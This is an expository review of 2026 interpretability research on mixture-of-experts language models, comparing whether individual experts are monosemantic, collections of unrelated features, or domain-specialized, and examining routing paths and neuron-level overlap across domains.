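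To test whether the labels predict an expert's effect, the researchers wrote new sentences from the labels alone. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They chose 30 random OLMoE experts, wrote 20 such cases for each, and ranked all the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target's score. In most cases the chosen expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80 percent of the time.

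OLMoE runs eight of its 64 experts on each token, so being among the top eight only means that the expert ran. An expert chosen at random would be inactive 87.5 percent of the time, which is close to the result for the control sentences. The contrast between the two sets of sentences is still good evidence that the labels predict when an expert runs, and the first-place rankings are evidence that it promotes the expected word. But sentences written from a label can't show what else the expert does. The researchers don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

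### Experts as collections of unrelated features

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose nearly the opposite view. Their superposed specialization hypothesis is that each expert serves a collection of largely unrelated features. A layer has far fewer experts than text has fine-grained topics and constructions, so each expert has to handle several. An expert whose topics were similar would still have a coherent domain, but the hypothesis holds that they usually aren't.

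They give two reasons to expect this. First, unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert's neurons with little interference, whereas anatomy and disease would often need the same neurons at once. This is the toy models' argument for superposition, applied to experts. Second, training usually penalizes uneven use of the experts. If a batch of training text is mostly code, this penalty pushes the router to spread the code over many experts. The effect should be strongest for small batches, so this reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches had about 4 million tokens.

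Their method, RouterInterp, describes an expert in four steps:

1. For each token, compute the expert's margin, mᵢ = hᵢ − τᵢ, where hᵢ is its router score and τᵢ is the score it must beat to run.
2. For each active SAE feature f, estimate how much the margin would fall without it, as z_f d_f · ∇mᵢ. Here z_f is the feature's activation and d_f its write direction.
3. Average the positive effects over tokens where the expert runs, subtract the average over tokens where it doesn't, and keep the 45 features with the largest differences. Each feature can belong to only one expert.
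4. For each feature, show a language model passages where the feature is active and the expert runs, and passages where the feature is active but the expert doesn't run. The model then writes one description, keeping unrelated cases separate.

*RouterInterp* tested each description by having a second language model use it to pick out the passages in which the expert ran, which were 15 of every 100. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the descriptions had a mean F1 score of 0.49. A simple list of the tokens that most often go to each expert scored 0.30, and always answering "yes" would score 0.26. The improvement over the token list is about 65 percent, although the paper's conference abstract gives it as 57 percent. The descriptions are clearly informative, but with one of the two SAEs that *RouterInterp* used, more than half of the passages the descriptions picked out were wrong.

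Lasy and colleagues also ran the labeling method of *The Expert Strikes Back* under their own conditions. On OLMoE, where most labels had originally scored above 0.8, the mean score was 0.31. Much of the difference comes from the mix of examples. A label that matches 80 percent of an expert's passages and 20 percent of other passages has an F1 score of 0.80 when tested on ten of each. When tested on 15 of the expert's passages and 85 others, it matches 12 of the 15 and 17 of the 85, and its score drops to 0.55. The rest probably reflects a stricter judge and the use of ordinary passages instead of the expert's strongest ones. For 19 percent of OLMoE's experts, the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

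The direct evidence that an expert's features are unrelated to one another comes from the 20 features that best predict each expert. The researchers sorted written descriptions of all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning, then counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features occupied. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. They argue that the features of an expert with a single coherent domain would all fall in one cluster. Twenty features drawn at random from equal-sized clusters would occupy about 16.6.

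Requiring all of an expert's features to fall in one cluster is too strict. Even with only 50 clusters for everything in a model's text, a programming expert could easily have features in separate clusters for Java, web pages and databases. The result still shows that experts cover far more than one narrow topic. The written descriptions give examples, such as an expert that responds to both C++ preprocessor directives and spices.

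### Dividing a feature among experts

Counting how often the router selects an expert doesn't show how much the expert contributes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found a way to measure the contribution exactly. They trained an SAE on the output of a whole mixture layer, which is a weighted sum of expert outputs. For an active feature i with read direction wᵢ and bias bᵢ, the activation is therefore also a sum:

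fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · Eⱼ(x)) + bᵢ

Suppose three experts run with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their outputs have dot products of 4, 1 and −2 with the feature's read direction. Multiplying each weight by its dot product gives contributions of 2, 0.3 and −0.4, which add up to an activation of 1.4 after a bias of −0.5. Zhuo and colleagues counted only positive contributions, so the first expert's share is 2 / 2.3, or 87 percent.

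They applied this to layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 1,048,576 SAE features per layer, and averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens. They say an expert dominates a feature if its share is at least 20 percent. Between 57 and 62 percent of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85 to 93 percent had one or two. Different experts' sets of features were nearly disjoint. About 40 percent of expert pairs had no feature in common, and roughly half of an average expert's features belonged to it alone.

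Under this threshold, an expert can "dominate" a feature while supplying only a quarter of its activation, as when five other experts supply 15 percent each. Contributions were still much more concentrated than the routing weights. In layer 30, the largest contribution to a feature averaged 51 percent, compared with 23 percent for the largest routing weight.

Experts can have disjoint sets of features without being monosemantic. Dividing 1,048,576 features among 128 experts gives each about 8,200. An expert with that many features can have a theme, but it can hardly represent a single concept unless that concept is very broad.

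For layer 30, Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features from each expert's set and check how many fitted the expert's theme.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share of other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

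These themes are strong, but if expert 50 has a feature set of average size, about 1,100 of its features are unrelated to Java. Its Java-related features range from import statements to database keys. Java isn't confined to expert 50 either, since expert 47 is labeled "Chinese Java source code and technical documentation".

The four experts in the table are among the clearest. At least a dozen of the 128 labels combine unrelated themes, including "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". The true number of mixed experts may well be higher, because the labeling model was instructed to use at most nine words and to drop lighter themes that didn't fit.

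The split among experts is exact, but the SAE features are approximate and left 25 percent of the variance in layer 30 unexplained. The number of features per expert also depends on the SAE size researchers choose, and a wide SAE may split one concept into several features. Zhuo and colleagues suggest removing an expert to see whether the features it dominates change most, which would test their account directly.

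### How far the three accounts conflict

Most of the apparent conflict comes from looking at different inputs and different levels of detail. Labels based on an expert's strongest outputs describe only those cases. RouterInterp describes everything that makes the router choose an expert, including tokens for which the expert may output very little. The study of Qwen3 describes the features an expert supplies regardless of which other experts are active.

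An expert can have a strong theme even with the cluster counts in RouterInterp. Suppose 13 of an expert's 20 features (65 percent) belong to a broad theme that covers five of the 50 clusters, and the other seven are random. The 13 would occupy about 4.7 clusters and the seven about 6.6, for a total of 11.3, which is the average in gpt-oss-20b. An expert with several smaller, unrelated themes could produce the same count, so the count alone can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

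Researchers still disagree about whether one short label is enough to describe an expert. The OLMoE results favor Lasy and colleagues, because the same labeling method did much worse on ordinary passages. The mixed labels in Qwen3 also support them. But the Qwen3 themes are too strong to fit the extreme version of their hypothesis, in which the features that share an expert are unrelated.

The toy model helps explain how one of the two original claims can be true without the other. If the router puts concepts that rarely occur together in the same expert, neurons could become more monosemantic while the expert as a whole became less so.

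### Domains, tokens or tasks

An older debate is about what experts specialize in. Some researchers found experts that run mainly on one domain, such as code or biology. The developers of Mixtral found no clear pattern by topic, and other studies linked routing to token identity. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) describes another view, that apparent specialization only reflects the geometry of the vectors the router reads. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

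Part of its evidence is a measure of how far the tokens an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. The researchers grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters, and in late layers the finest grouping gave by far the highest scores. A finer grouping was almost certain to score higher, because merging categories can never make two distributions more different. But the large gap suggests that experts select within broad topics, since an expert that promoted all biology words equally strongly relative to the average would score about the same with coarse and fine groupings.

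The 128 expert labels from layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that one layer contains several kinds of specialization. GPT-5.5 sorted them into 11 groups, including 28 experts for computing and 20 for mathematics and reasoning. Another 36 belong to groups that aren't subjects, such as the form of the text, language, and names and identifiers. Sorting text by subject would miss these 36 experts. Looking only at tokens would also miss much of what the Java expert does, such as a feature that is active on "<=" only in the loop condition of a binary search.

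In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether individual neurons specialize by domain. For each of nine kinds of text, such as medical text, mathematics and code, they ranked the neurons in six mixture-of-experts models by how much they added to the output. The top 6.25 percent of neurons overlapped by 58 to 74 percent between two samples of the same kind of text, but by only 15 to 24 percent between different kinds.

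The router explains part of this, since it tends to send text of one kind to the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected from choosing neurons at random within each expert while keeping the number from each expert fixed. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. So different kinds of text rely on different neurons even within the same expert, and most experts serve several kinds. This fits both sides of the older debate, because an expert can receive more medical text than others due to its many neurons that matter for medicine, and still hold neurons for law and code. But a neuron that matters mostly for medical text isn't necessarily monosemantic.

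Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, studied which parts of a token's vector can affect the router's choice of expert. A router with 32 experts scores the vector with 32 weight vectors, so any part perpendicular to all of them can't affect the choice. In the middle layers of six mixture-of-experts models, information about language, token identity and position lay mostly in this perpendicular part. This is evidence against the view that middle-layer routing mainly follows token identity, though such information does reach the router in the first and last layers.

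They agree that single experts are polysemantic and propose a better unit, the path, which is the sequence of top-ranked experts, one per layer, that a token passes through. In gpt-oss-20b, "overseas" and two Chinese words for it followed the same path through layers 8 to 16. With 32 experts in each of these nine layers, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths, so tokens that share a path should be similar whatever the experts do.

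In a separate comparison, Ye and colleagues grouped tokens by the part of their vectors visible to the router and then by the invisible part. At least 95 percent of the groups were interpretable in both cases. Ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 different ones for the visible part and 1.1 for the invisible part, so the visible part has more to do with a token's role than with its spelling. However, a path with a clear meaning doesn't give its experts clear meanings, because each of the nine experts also lies on a vast number of other paths.
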